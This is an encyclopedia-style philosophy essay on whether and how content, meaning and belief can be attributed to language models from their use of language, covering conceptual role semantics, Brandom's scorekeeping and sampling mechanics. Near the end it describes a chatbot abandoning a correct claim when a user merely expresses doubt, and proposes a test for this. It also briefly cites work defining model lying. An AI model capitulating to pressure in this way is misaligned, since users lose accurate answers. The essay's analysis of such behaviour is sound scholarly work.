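# Attributing content to AI systems from their use of language: the criteria and where they fail

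## What it is to attribute content, and what counts as use

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce sentences that people read as claims about the world. To attribute content to such a system is to say what its words, outputs or internal states are about, so that they can be true or false, correct or incorrect. Philosophers disagree about whether a model's outputs have content, whether the model itself means or believes anything, and what evidence bears on either question. A long tradition in the philosophy of language approaches such questions by looking at use, which includes both what a speaker does with words and what the speaker would do with them. Language models are a hard test for that tradition because they use language very well but differ from human speakers in almost every other respect.

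### Three questions about one answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a bat is a mammal, and it answers, "Yes, a bat is a mammal." We can ask what that sentence means in English, what the chatbot means by it, if anything, and whether the chatbot believes that bats are mammals. When people talk to each other, the answers to these three questions nearly always agree, so it's easy to mistake them for a single question.

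What a sentence means, what a speaker means by it, and what the speaker believes are distinct. When a tape recorder plays "a bat is a mammal", the sentence is still English and still true, but the recorder means nothing by it. A student who thinks bats are birds may write the same sentence because she knows what the examiner wants. She means that a bat is a mammal, but she doesn't believe it. Most people who do believe it go years without saying so.

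"Bat" is two words with one spelling, one for the flying animal and one for the piece of sports equipment. The conventions of English therefore allow two readings of a sentence containing "bat", and one can be true while the other is false. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the speaker's intention must determine which reading is meant. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. It is in fact sports equipment, and everyone else can see this and takes her to mean the equipment. They expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, which makes sense only if her "bat" meant the animal. Since they think language models lack the right kind of intentions, they conclude that the models' outputs have no meaning of any sort.

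Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, disagree about the sentence. Using the output "Madrid is the capital of Spain" from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, they distinguish the string, the English sentence with its ordinary meaning, and whatever Claude might mean by producing it. They argue only that the output is a real English sentence that expresses a truth. Meaning in this sense is "a low bar", which a system can clear without a mind, intentions or rationality. If they are right, the answer about bats is meaningful and true, but we have learned very little about the chatbot. It is harder to establish what the chatbot means by the answer and what it believes.

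Much talk about AI assumes answers to questions about what a system believes or wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda 2025) discusses a definition on which a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. On that definition, calling a false answer a lie requires some view of what the model believes. Claims about welfare can depend on similar assumptions. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) considers several theories, including one on which a life goes well to the extent that desires are satisfied. Applying that theory to an AI system requires some view of what, if anything, the system wants.

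### Content and the facts that fix it

Beliefs and desires have two components, an attitude and a content. If one person believes that bats are mammals, another doubts it, and a third hopes it is true, their attitudes differ but the content is the same. Philosophers often call such a content a proposition. They also take sentences to express propositions, so the same vocabulary can cover both what the chatbot's sentence means and what the chatbot believes.

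"Theory of meaning" can refer to two different projects. A semantic theory assigns contents to the expressions of a language, while a metasemantic theory states the facts that give those expressions their contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) compares these projects to two ways an anthropologist might study table manners. The anthropologist might describe the manners of one community, or ask how any set of manners comes to govern a group at all. The disputes about language models are mostly metasemantic. People agree on what "mammal" means in English but dispute which facts about a system, if any, would make it true that the system means mammal by "mammal".

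An answer has to meet two constraints. The first is that two words can apply to exactly the same things and still differ in content. Suppose, as in an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, that the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys. "Every animal with a heart has a heart" is trivial, but "every animal with a heart has kidneys" is informative, and a person could believe the first without having an opinion on the second. So a metasemantic theory has to explain how a speaker's word can mean having a heart rather than having kidneys, even though no animal has one without the other.

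The other constraint is that content must leave room for error. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) illustrates this with a frog whose neural state responds to flies and sometimes to bees. If the state means whatever causes it, then it means "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong. A careless account of a chatbot's words has a similar problem. If "mammal" in its outputs meant whatever it applies the word to, a chatbot that called a penguin a mammal would be right, because "mammal" would mean a category that includes penguins.

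### Use as evidence and use as what content is

A use-based criterion attributes content to a system on the basis of its outputs and dispositions alone, without appeal to its intentions, causal history or inner workings. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide their question into one about internal representations and one about dispositions to act. A use-based criterion relies only on the dispositions.

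Few people dispute that use is evidence of content. A linguist learning an undocumented language watches what its speakers say and when, rather than examining their brains. The stronger claim is that use constitutes content, so that for a word to have a certain meaning just is for it to have a certain use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* distinguishes this claim from the near-platitude that words mean what they do because of how people use them. It also gives the counterexamples of hammers and the word "abracadabra", which have uses but no meaning. Anyone who holds that meaning is use therefore has to specify which kind of use.

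Some people treat use as evidence of meaning and others think it constitutes meaning, and the two views differ on what could lead someone to withdraw an attribution. Suppose a chatbot has answered ten thousand questions about mammals without a mistake. Someone who treats use as evidence will conclude that it probably means mammal by "mammal", but may drop that conclusion on learning that all the questions were in its training data. Millière and Buckner likewise treat performance as at best defeasible evidence of an underlying competence. Someone who thinks use constitutes meaning has no reason to care about the training data as such, and would change their mind only because of further use, such as mistakes when the questions are reworded. In practice the two views will often lead to the same verdict, since memorised answers tend to fail under rewording. They disagree about a system that would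 use the word correctly in every condition but whose history or internal workings look wrong.

Criteria for attributing content also differ in logical strength. If a pattern of use is sufficient for a content, every system with the pattern has the content. If the pattern is necessary, a system without it lacks the content, but a system with it may lack the content too. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a formulation from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman that gives a condition both necessary and sufficient: a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. This does not imply that having beliefs consists in being predictable in this way. The two might always go together because beliefs cause predictable behaviour, while believing itself consists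 in something else.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take that distinction from the philosopher William Child, who also distinguishes pure from supplemented views. On a pure view, being interpretable as a believer is enough for being one, while on a supplemented view it is enough only when certain background conditions hold. The supplement is motivated by cases like the thermometer, whose behaviour one can predict by crediting it with beliefs about the temperature and a desire to report them. A critic of use-based criteria may deny on similar grounds that the right use is sufficient, but still accept that it is necessary. An engineer can rely on a behavioural test while thinking only that it usually gives the right answer.

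There are three main families of use-based view. On conceptual role accounts, the content of an expression or state is its place in a network of inferences, inputs and actions. Robert Brandom's inferentialism treats the relations in that network as norms, so a claim's content is what it commits a speaker to, what entitles the speaker to make it, and what it excludes. Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict and make rational sense of its behaviour.

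### How a language model produces text

A system's use of language has to include its dispositions as well as its past outputs. Its dispositions are what it would do in a given condition, whether or not that condition ever arises. Most people have never said whether a vole is a mammal, yet there is little doubt what they would say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions explains that a disposition is specified by its stimulus and its manifestation. For solubility in water, the stimulus is being put in water and the manifestation is dissolving. A sugar cube is soluble even if it never gets wet. For a chatbot, the stimulus and the manifestation are both text, and the process that produces one from the other affects what the chatbot's dispositions can be like.

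A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁). In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program randomly samples one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the process repeats.

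The model bases its next prediction on the text in its context window. This text includes the user's messages, the model's own earlier words, and usually a system prompt, an instruction that the developer places before the user's messages without showing it to the user.

Temperature is a setting that controls how adventurous the sampling is. The model first gives each token w a score s(w), and the probability at temperature T is

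P_T(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the model's own distribution stands. A lower temperature sharpens it and a higher one flattens it. In the example above, T = 0.5 would raise "all" from 44% to about 58%, and T = 2 would lower it to about 35%.

The procedure for picking tokens also affects what a model writes, even when the model and prompt stay the same. Slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture illustrate this with three continuations of "The city of Paris is". Always taking the most likely token yields "the capital of France". Sampling from the entire distribution yields "accordion Tuesday gravel", though this example is exaggerated. Sampling only from the most likely tokens, up to 90% of the total probability, yields "known for its stunning architecture".

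The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train the model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a collection of text that often contains trillions of words. The resulting model can continue a passage plausibly but is bad at following instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, which makes helpful and accurate answers more likely. After that, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, prompting does not update them, and only the context and the activity it causes in the network change from one prompt to the next.

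Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from this description that a model only predicts tokens and therefore means nothing. This inference mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete account of what the system does.

### What a model would say

So what would the chatbot say if someone asked whether a bat is a mammal? Strictly speaking, there is no single thing that it would say. Each possible answer has a probability, which one gets by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens in order:

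P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁),

where x is the text so far and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer. Suppose "Yes" has a 98% chance of coming first and "No" has 2%. Then about one conversation in fifty opens with "No", and from that point the model is continuing a text in which the speaker has just denied that bats are mammals. It may correct itself. It may also go on to explain, quite fluently, that bats are a kind of bird. Hattangadi and Schoubye point to this path-dependence as a contrast with human speakers: at any temperature above zero, a model can give inconsistent answers to one question on different occasions, and nothing in the context need account for the difference.

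Philosophers already discuss dispositions of this sort. The site Generative Science calls them propensities, or probabilistic dispositions, and contrasts them with what J. L. Mackie called "sure-fire" dispositions, such as that of salt, which dissolves in water every time. A radioactive atom's tendency to decay within the hour is a propensity, and so is a chatbot's tendency to answer "Yes", though the chatbot's stimulus is all the preceding text, not just the question. If a system prompt asks the chatbot to speak as someone who takes their zoology from Leviticus, which lists bats among the birds, the chance of "Yes" could fall a lot.

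A model's own words can have an effect like this even when the prompt stays the same. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, reason about a case several times from the same prompt. One case was whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf. After each stretch of reasoning, they repeatedly asked the model for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case was associated with which stretch of reasoning the model had written.

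This leaves two ways to describe a model's dispositions. If the weights and sampling settings are fixed, the function from texts to probabilities is the same in every conversation, so in that sense the dispositions never change. Dispositions can also be described within a single conversation, and in that sense the probability of "Yes" may be very different from one conversation to the next. Anyone proposing a use-based criterion needs to specify which description it relies on. They also need a policy on the 2% of cases that begin with "No", which might be slips or might be part of how the model uses the word "mammal". With people, the rough practice is to discount what they said while joking, drunk or half asleep. It is much less clear what the counterpart would be for a model.

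## Meaning as a pattern of use: conceptual role accounts

The letters in "bat" have no connection to flying animals, and another language could give them a different meaning, so the word's meaning must come from elsewhere. A mental picture of a bat isn't enough to supply it, because the picture needs interpreting too. It could stand for bats, for mammals or for one particular bat. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that whatever accompanied a sign "would for us just be another sign", and he proposed looking at what people do with signs instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the modern view to his line that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language", which he offered for a large class of cases, though not for all.

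Ordinary practice supports the conceptual role account, since we say that a foreign word means the same as an English one when it does the same job. The account also explains why reacting reliably to something isn't enough for having a concept of it. A thermostat reacts to heat but has no concept of heat, whereas someone with the concept of red can pick out red things and also knows that they are coloured and aren't blue. It also explains how "has a heart" and "has kidneys" can differ in meaning even if they apply to the same animals, because the phrases have different places in people's reasoning.

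*Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block 1997) adds an argument from science. Physics students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by solving problems with them, and nobody can define these terms without using others from the same group. If meaning is use, this is expected, because learning to use the words is learning what they mean. The view also explains why a modern scientist can't simply translate eighteenth-century writing about phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off. The word "principle" had a role in that theory that no modern term has.

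### From seeing to saying to doing

Hammers have uses too, so the idea that meaning is use leaves open which uses give a word its meaning. In the 1950s Wilfrid Sellars described three kinds of transition that speakers learn to make: from perception to words, from words to other words, and from words to action. *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI* (Janović and Babič, 2026) illustrates them with a cable car. Someone who sees one and says "cable car" makes a language-entry transition. Someone who hears "Beware, cable car!" and steps off the tracks makes a language-exit transition. Concluding from "It has been raining" that the streets are wet would be a transition within language.

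Sellars put most weight on the steps from words to words, especially what he called material inferences. One can conclude "Whales do not lay eggs" from "Whales are mammals", and this inference is good because of its subject matter rather than its grammar. Replacing "whales" with "platypuses" keeps the grammar the same but leads from a truth to a falsehood.

If speaking a language requires understanding its rules, a child would seem to need another language to understand them in. Sellars answers that the child doesn't have to represent the rules at all, because adults reinforce some of the child's responses and not others until the child's talk fits the pattern. Janović and Babič liken this to training a language model, where an algorithm plays the adults' part. Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars never clearly explains what the moves and transitions are. Block, Gilbert Harman and Paul Horwich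 have tried to be more definite.

### Causal roles and laws of acceptance

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, identifies a symbol's conceptual role with part of its causes and effects, namely the part that matters to reasoning and decisions, and so to how a creature gets from what it senses to what it does. He imagines a creature that thinks in an inner notation and has the sentence FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. The arrow means "if … then", in the logician's sense, if the sentence has effects like these:

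- When FELIX IS A CAT is also present, the creature tends to write FELIX IS AN ANIMAL.
- When FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL is present, it tends not to write FELIX IS A CAT, and to write FELIX IS NOT A CAT instead.
- When the question is whether Felix is an animal, it tends to check whether Felix is a cat.

Block describes these as tendencies to write down symbols so that his explanation of meaning doesn't presuppose meaning. He also has to leave much of what happens with symbols out of their conceptual role. He points out that only some of the effects of herring belong to their culinary role, and that amusing penguins, for example, does not. Similarly, how fast someone gets from a premise to a conclusion doesn't affect what the symbols mean. It is much harder to say which of the remaining inferences constitute a word's meaning and which merely reflect the speaker's other beliefs.

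In the definition Janović and Babič quote, Horwich holds that a word gets its meaning from the one basic non-semantic property that explains its overall use. That property is always a law, roughly that speakers regularly accept certain sentences containing the word in certain circumstances. For "red", the law is roughly that people tend to accept "that's red" when they look at a red surface. People also order red paint and argue over whether a sofa is more red than orange. Horwich claims that all this follows from the basic tendency together with other facts, such as the meanings of the other words. The law is an idealisation, like the gas laws, and bad light or a slip of the tongue can cause exceptions. Accepting a sentence means reasoning and acting as if it were true, as when someone who accepts "the bridge is unsafe" plans another route.

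Janović and Babič think a chatbot comes close to satisfying this account, since its use of most words matches the community's almost perfectly. They are less sure that it follows the laws in any sense beyond the way the Earth follows the law of gravity. One reason they give is that Horwich sometimes looks for self-correction, whereas a chatbot revises an answer only when someone prompts it to. That was a fair description of early chatbots, but models that write out their reasoning before answering now often correct their own mistakes as they reason.

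### What it takes to mean "and"

Logical words make the easiest test, because their roles are so simple. The introduction rule for "and" permits the step from two separate claims to their conjunction, and the elimination rules permit the steps back:

A, B ⊢ A and B

A and B ⊢ A

A and B ⊢ B

Here ⊢ means that what is on the right follows from what is on the left. Hattangadi and Schoubye reject this view, but they point out that if meaning conjunction by "and" is just being disposed to conform to these rules, then an AI model with that disposition means conjunction too.

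A model's next-token probabilities don't measure the disposition. After "Felix is a cat and Rex is a dog", the probability that the next sentence is "Rex is a dog" is tiny, because people seldom repeat what they have just written. In a version of the theory that Block discusses, Hartry Field defines a sentence's conceptual role by its conditional probabilities given other sentences, but these probabilities measure how confident a thinker would be in one sentence given another, not how likely one is to follow the other in a text.

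So acceptance has to show up in what the model does with a sentence, such as whether it answers yes when asked if the sentence is true and whether it relies on the sentence later. Suppose a user writes that Ana is in Lima and, in a later message, that Ben is in Oslo. A model that means conjunction by "and" should agree that Ana is in Lima and Ben is in Oslo. Given only the conjunction, it should agree to each part. If it learns that Ben has left Oslo, it should withdraw the conjunction but keep the claim about Ana.

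It should also do this for any subject matter, including new sentences and sentences with made-up words. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023) gives an example that shows why a fixed stock of cases isn't enough. A system that draws a "red circle on the sea" by choosing among three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds can get all 27 combinations right just by comparing the words with a stored list. Today's chatbots aren't limited in this way, and they pass simple tests with "and" almost every time.

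The rules cover "and" only where it joins sentences. In "Ana and Ben met" it joins names, and the sentence doesn't imply that Ana met. The rules also fit "but" equally well, since "she is poor but honest" is true exactly when "she is poor and honest" is. A model therefore needs further dispositions to mean "and" rather than "but".

The introduction rule also needs adjusting for a system with degrees of confidence. If p and q are the probabilities that a thinker gives to A and to B, consistency requires only that

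max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q).

Someone who is 90% sure of each of two claims should be between 80% and 90% sure of both. But someone who is 98% sure of each of fifty independent claims should be only about 36% sure that all fifty are true, since 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. So a chatbot that accepts every sentence in a long report but won't vouch for the whole may still mean conjunction by "and". Rating a conjunction as likelier than one of its parts would violate the rules of probability. Yet psychologists have found that people do this too when the conjunction makes a more plausible story, and we still take them to mean conjunction by "and".

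An account that explains meaning as a pattern of use has to discount some mistakes. Block left open whether conceptual roles should be based on what people actually do, including their fallacies, or on what they would ideally do. Horwich's laws of word use are idealisations from the start, but the same behaviour can fit more than one idealisation, which is the root of Kripke's problem about rules.

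### Learning roles from text

The best-known application of these ideas to language models is a reply to the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In 2020 they imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people's messages and learns to use their words, but has never seen anything on land. It couldn't pick out a coconut if it had to. They concluded that a model trained only on text can't learn meanings.

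Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that this assumes reference determines meaning, and that much of our vocabulary suggests otherwise. "Justice" has no object to point to, and we understand "perpetual motion machine" although none can exist. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" has little to do with what stamps look like. A country could issue stamps of clear glass, or stamps too small to see, and intelligent ants might use stamps made of scent. All of these are things you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. The word's role connects it with "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and a change in one of these affects the others. When credit cards came in, for example, people knew right away that they could pay for stamps with them.

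Piantadosi and Hill think a system could learn conceptual roles from text, because people's concepts shaped the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a 1980 result in which physicists reconstructed the geometry of a system with several dimensions from a record of only one. There is some evidence that models recover structure in this way. In one study they cite, a model trained only on text had recovered important parts of the geometry of colour, meaning which colours are close to which.

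They conclude that models probably have some important aspects of meaning. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, so the octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut" but has the rest. Likewise, "water" meant something before anyone knew that water is H₂O, and the discovery enriched the word's role. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of those working on language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

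Piantadosi and Hill define conceptual roles as relations between internal states, so their criterion isn't strictly based on use. Two systems could give the same answers about stamps even if their internal states were related differently, and then they might mean different things. Good answers are therefore only evidence of the roles inside a system. Block also counts what a symbol does inside a head or a computer as part of its use. Horwich comes closer to a criterion based on outputs and dispositions, since he thinks one can infer what people accept from what they say and do.

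Internal roles also call for different evidence. Much of the evidence Piantadosi and Hill cite is that a model gives similar vectors, the lists of numbers with which it represents words, to words that people judge similar. But "hot" and "cold" appear in much the same sentences, so their vectors tend to be close, even though "the soup is hot" rules out "the soup is cold". Similarity between vectors can therefore fail to capture this incompatibility, which an inferential role has to include. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the related doubt that the processing in a model may not resemble the inferences that conceptual role semantics describes.

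Researchers can test whether an internal state plays a supposed role by changing the state and checking whether the model's conclusions change as expected. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal states, and the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. A comparable test for "stamp" would alter whatever state supposedly carries the information that someone has paid the postage, then check whether the model still predicts that the letter will arrive.

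### The AND-gate objection

According to Piantadosi and Hill, a symbol AND means conjunction only if it interacts in the right way with symbols such as TRUE and FALSE. They borrow a technique from mathematical logic, Church encoding, in which the parts of one system mimic the behaviour of another. In the textbook version, TRUE is a procedure that takes two inputs and returns the first, FALSE is a procedure that returns the second, and

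AND(p, q) = p(q, p).

So AND(TRUE, FALSE) = TRUE(FALSE, TRUE) = FALSE, and the other three combinations also give the correct results. These procedures play the roles of conjunction and the truth values only because of how they act on one another, and none of them has anything to do with truth on its own.

Hattangadi and Schoubye object that many things have this structure. An AND-gate is an electronic component whose output is at high voltage only when both of its inputs are. If we write 1 for high and 0 for low, the gate has the truth table of "and", but it doesn't mean "and". The 1s and 0s could equally stand for bright and dim. They grant, for the sake of argument, that conceptual role semantics is right about logical words and that models conform to the rules. But they argue that a model's "and" expresses conjunction only if the things it joins express propositions, and they think a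 model's outputs never do.

Their example becomes stronger if we write 1 for low and 0 for high. The same gate then has the truth table of "or", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. Nothing inside the circuit determines whether it matches "and" or "or".

A defender of conceptual roles can agree about the gate, because a single gate has hardly any conceptual role. A model's "and" joins sentences such as "Ana is in Lima" and "Ben is in Oslo", which are themselves connected to other sentences, such as "Ana is in Peru" and "Ana is not in Oslo with Ben". On a conceptual role account, these connections give the sentences their content. The premise that a model's outputs express no propositions is then the point in dispute. Hattangadi and Schoubye support it with a separate argument about speakers' intentions, and the objection to "and" is only as strong as that argument.

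Adding more connections between words doesn't entirely remove the difficulty. If we swap true and false throughout a system of logic, and also swap "and" and "or", all the truth tables still come out right. We can tell which interpretation fits a person because people say "it's raining" when it rains, and then take an umbrella. If someone said it only in dry weather, and left the umbrella at home each time, we would suspect that what looked like affirming a sentence was their way of denying it. That is a good reason to include perception and action in conceptual role.

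### Where a role begins and ends

Block's account of conceptual role included sensory input and behaviour from the start, since he held that a role mediates between them. Millière and Buckner consider this an acute problem for language models, which they think have neither in any straightforward sense. Philosophers disagree about how far roles extend, and they also use the terms differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a role short-armed if it includes only steps between words, and long-armed if it also includes perception and action. For Block, a short-armed role may include perception and action but stops at the skin, while a long-armed role extends to the things that people perceive and act on.

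Block's distinction matters because of a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is another substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O, though it looks and tastes the same. A woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth have the same sensations, reason alike and reach for a glass in the same way, so "water" has the same role inside both their bodies. Yet her word plausibly refers to H₂O and her double's to XYZ. Harman lets roles extend into the environment, so on his account the two roles differ. Block confines roles to the body and adds reference, which another theory has to explain, as a second component of meaning. Jerry Fodor accused him of assuming that if you subtract the world from meaning, what remains is still meaning. Block replied that what remains need only be one of the things that determine meaning.

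A text-only chatbot has very little of either kind of role beyond the steps between words. It does receive and produce text, and for a few words that may be enough. When a user writes in French and the chatbot answers "your message is in French", it is responding to the thing it describes. For "red" or "cable car" it has only other people's descriptions. Janović and Babič conclude that a language model needs no entry or exit rules because it has no sensors and no means of acting. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further, arguing that even if a model reproduces the pattern of human conceptual roles, the copy may lack what made the original meaningful, because human roles rest on sensory and bodily experience and on shared norms.

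That objection is much stronger against a text-only model than against many of the systems in use in 2026. Leading chatbots accept images, and many can work as agents, which search the web, edit files and operate other software. When a user shows such a chatbot a photograph of a cable car and it says "cable car", it makes an entry transition, with a camera in place of an eye. When an agent concludes that a file is a duplicate and deletes it, the transition goes from words to action, and the agent can then list the folder's contents to check that the file has gone. In 2022 Piantadosi and Hill described a remaining gap in multimodal models, which process images or sound as well as text. These models couldn't simulate situations in which their own behaviour affects their environment. Agents that plan, act and check the result have partly closed that gap.

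On a conceptual role account, the command to delete a file must be connected in the right way with the agent's reasoning. The agent should be more likely to delete the file if its reasoning includes "this file is a duplicate" and less likely if it includes "this is the only copy". A critic might object that the agent only writes more text and another program deletes the file, but a brain also only sends signals, which muscles turn into movement.

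Some words are better connected to the world than others. An AI agent can inspect and change folders, so the role of "folder" extends to folders themselves. "Red" is connected to plenty of perception but less action, and "itch" to neither. Lacking a sense needn't prevent a system from sharing our meanings, however, because people can lack one too. Fodor raised the case of Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from an early age and yet could mean what anyone else means by "water tastes great". Block replies that long-armed roles, which extend to things in the world, can explain this, since hers reached the same water as everyone else's. The same reply could be given for a model connected to water through photographs rather than taste.

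A word's role includes what a system would do with it, so its connections to perception remain even when they aren't being used. A person in a dark room still means red by "red", since she would recognise the colour if someone turned on the light. A multimodal chatbot in a text-only conversation is in a similar position, but a model never trained on images is not, even if the two write exactly the same sentences.

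## Meaning as commitments and entitlements: Brandom's inferentialism

If a conceptual role consists of a speaker's dispositions to draw inferences, it includes her dispositions to make mistakes. Someone who knows that bats are mammals and that all mammals have lungs should conclude that bats have lungs, but she may never do so, or may draw the wrong conclusion. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) and *Articulating Reasons* (2000), the American philosopher Robert Brandom argues that content depends on which inferences speakers ought to make, regardless of which ones they actually make.

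On this view, a chatbot could draw all the right inferences without being bound by any of them. Philosophers who accept Brandom's account disagree about whether today's chatbots are in that position.

### What an assertion does

In Brandom's terms, someone who asserts that bats are mammals undertakes a commitment to that claim and to whatever follows from it, including that bats suckle their young, even if she has never thought about it. Her listeners may repeat the claim and rely on it, and if challenged, they can refer the challenger to her. She then has to show that she was entitled to say it, perhaps by giving a reason or naming the zoologist who told her. If the claim is about something she saw, she might point out that she is a reliable observer.

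A man who predicts rain because of his horoscope is committed to the prediction but not entitled to it. But people usually presume that speakers are entitled to what they say. Brandom thinks they have to, because if every claim needed a defence in advance, the defence would need one too. A challenge should therefore come with reasons of its own. Horty (2026), reviewing Brandom and Ulf Hlobil's *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons*, likewise describes a challenger as someone with reasons to the contrary.

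Brandom uses commitment and entitlement to define three relations between claims:

- Commitment to one claim can bring commitment to another. Anyone who says that an animal is a bat is committed to its being a mammal.
- Entitlement to one claim can bring entitlement to another. Someone entitled to say that a match is dry and well made is normally entitled to say that it will light when struck, though she isn't committed to saying so.
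- Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. A person can be committed both to an animal's being a bat and to its being a bird, but then she is entitled to neither claim.

Incompatibility is enough to define a kind of entailment. If Inc(p) is the set of claims incompatible with p, then

p entails q if and only if Inc(q) ⊆ Inc(p).

Anything that rules out an animal's being a mammal also rules out its being a bat, so "it is a bat" entails "it is a mammal". The reverse fails, because "it is a whale" rules out its being a bat but not its being a mammal. This definition of entailment doesn't use the notions of truth or reference, which Brandom wants to explain through inference rather than explaining inference through them.

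Most of these inferences are material in Sellars's sense, meaning that their subject matter makes them good. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give the example of someone who has twenty dollars and infers that she can buy a twenty-dollar paperback. Brandom doubts that anyone could list all the premises a logician might say she is leaving out, such as that there is a bookshop nearby. A dry match will light if you strike it, but not in a very strong electromagnetic field, unless it is inside a metal cage that blocks the field, and even then it won't light without oxygen. People make such inferences without a complete list of exceptions. On his view, a sentence like "if it's a bat, it's a mammal" puts into words an inference that people could already make, which explains the title of his book *Making It Explicit*.

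### Rules that nobody looks up

Regulism is Brandom's name for the view that speakers consult, perhaps unconsciously, the rules of inference that meaning depends on. This view leads to a regress, because people can apply a rule wrongly. If applying it correctly meant consulting another rule about how to apply it, that rule would need another, and nobody could ever start. The argument comes from Wittgenstein. *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There…* (Sambrotta, 2023) uses it against the idea that a computer could follow the rules of language just by having them as programmed instructions.

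Regularists avoid the regress by saying that following a rule is just behaving regularly. But then nobody could make the same mistake regularly. A student who writes "bats are birds" in every exam is as regular as one who gets it right. (Any finite stretch of behaviour also fits many regularities, so it's unclear which of them would be the rule.) A regularist could reply that a mistake is whatever other people correct. Brandom thinks the same problem then arises for corrections, since people can also correct each other wrongly, as when a referee disallows a good goal.

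Brandom's alternative is that norms are implicit in what people do. People treat one another's claims as correct or incorrect, and they can assess those reactions too. He doesn't try to reduce these norms to facts about behaviour, so his theory is awkward to use as a test for AI systems. No list of dispositions would logically imply that a chatbot, or a person, has commitments. But one can treat the chatbot as a participant in a conversation and see how well that works.

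### Keeping score on a chatbot

Brandom borrowed the idea of scorekeeping from David Lewis, who compared conversation to baseball. In both, the score determines which moves are proper, and each move changes the score. In Brandom's version, every participant keeps track of everyone's commitments and entitlements, including their own.

Suppose a user is writing a children's quiz with a chatbot's help. The user suggests "No mammal can fly" as an answer, and the chatbot agrees. Later, while explaining another question, it writes that bats are mammals and that they can fly. The user points out the conflict, and the chatbot withdraws the claim that no mammal can fly. A careful user would keep this score for the chatbot:

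| Claim | After it agrees to the quiz answer | After it explains about bats | After it withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mammal can fly | committed, entitled | committed, not entitled | not committed |
| Bats are mammals | not committed | committed, not entitled | committed, entitled |
| Bats can fly | not committed | committed, not entitled | committed, entitled |
| Some mammals can fly | excluded | committed, not entitled | committed, entitled |

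The chatbot never said that some mammals can fly, but what it said about bats commits it to that. Someone who thought that bats only glide would attribute the same commitments to the chatbot, since its claims conflict with each other whatever she believes about bats. But she wouldn't count it as entitled to say that bats can fly, even after the withdrawal. The user also needs a score for herself, since she suggested the wrong answer. A chatbot that was really keeping score would also record that she suggested it, and wouldn't apologise as if the mistake were all its own.

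So far, we know only that the chatbot wrote a sentence that looks like a withdrawal. If its commitments have changed, what it does next should change too. The wrong answer shouldn't appear in the final quiz. If the user asks whether a flying animal in a picture could be a mammal, the chatbot shouldn't say no on the grounds that it flies.

The chatbot should also be responding to the conflict between the claims, and not just to the user's displeasure. A model may give up a correct claim when a user does no more than express doubt. One could test for this by comparing how often it withdraws a claim in two conditions:

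D = P(withdraws | user points out a real conflict) − P(withdraws | user only says "Are you sure?").

If the two probabilities were 95% and 90%, the withdrawals would have little to do with reasons. Probabilities of 95% and 5% would be much better evidence that the withdrawals depended on reasons. The chatbot should also withdraw the right claim. It could make its answers consistent by denying that bats are mammals, but the evidence that bats are mammals is far better than the evidence for the quiz answer.

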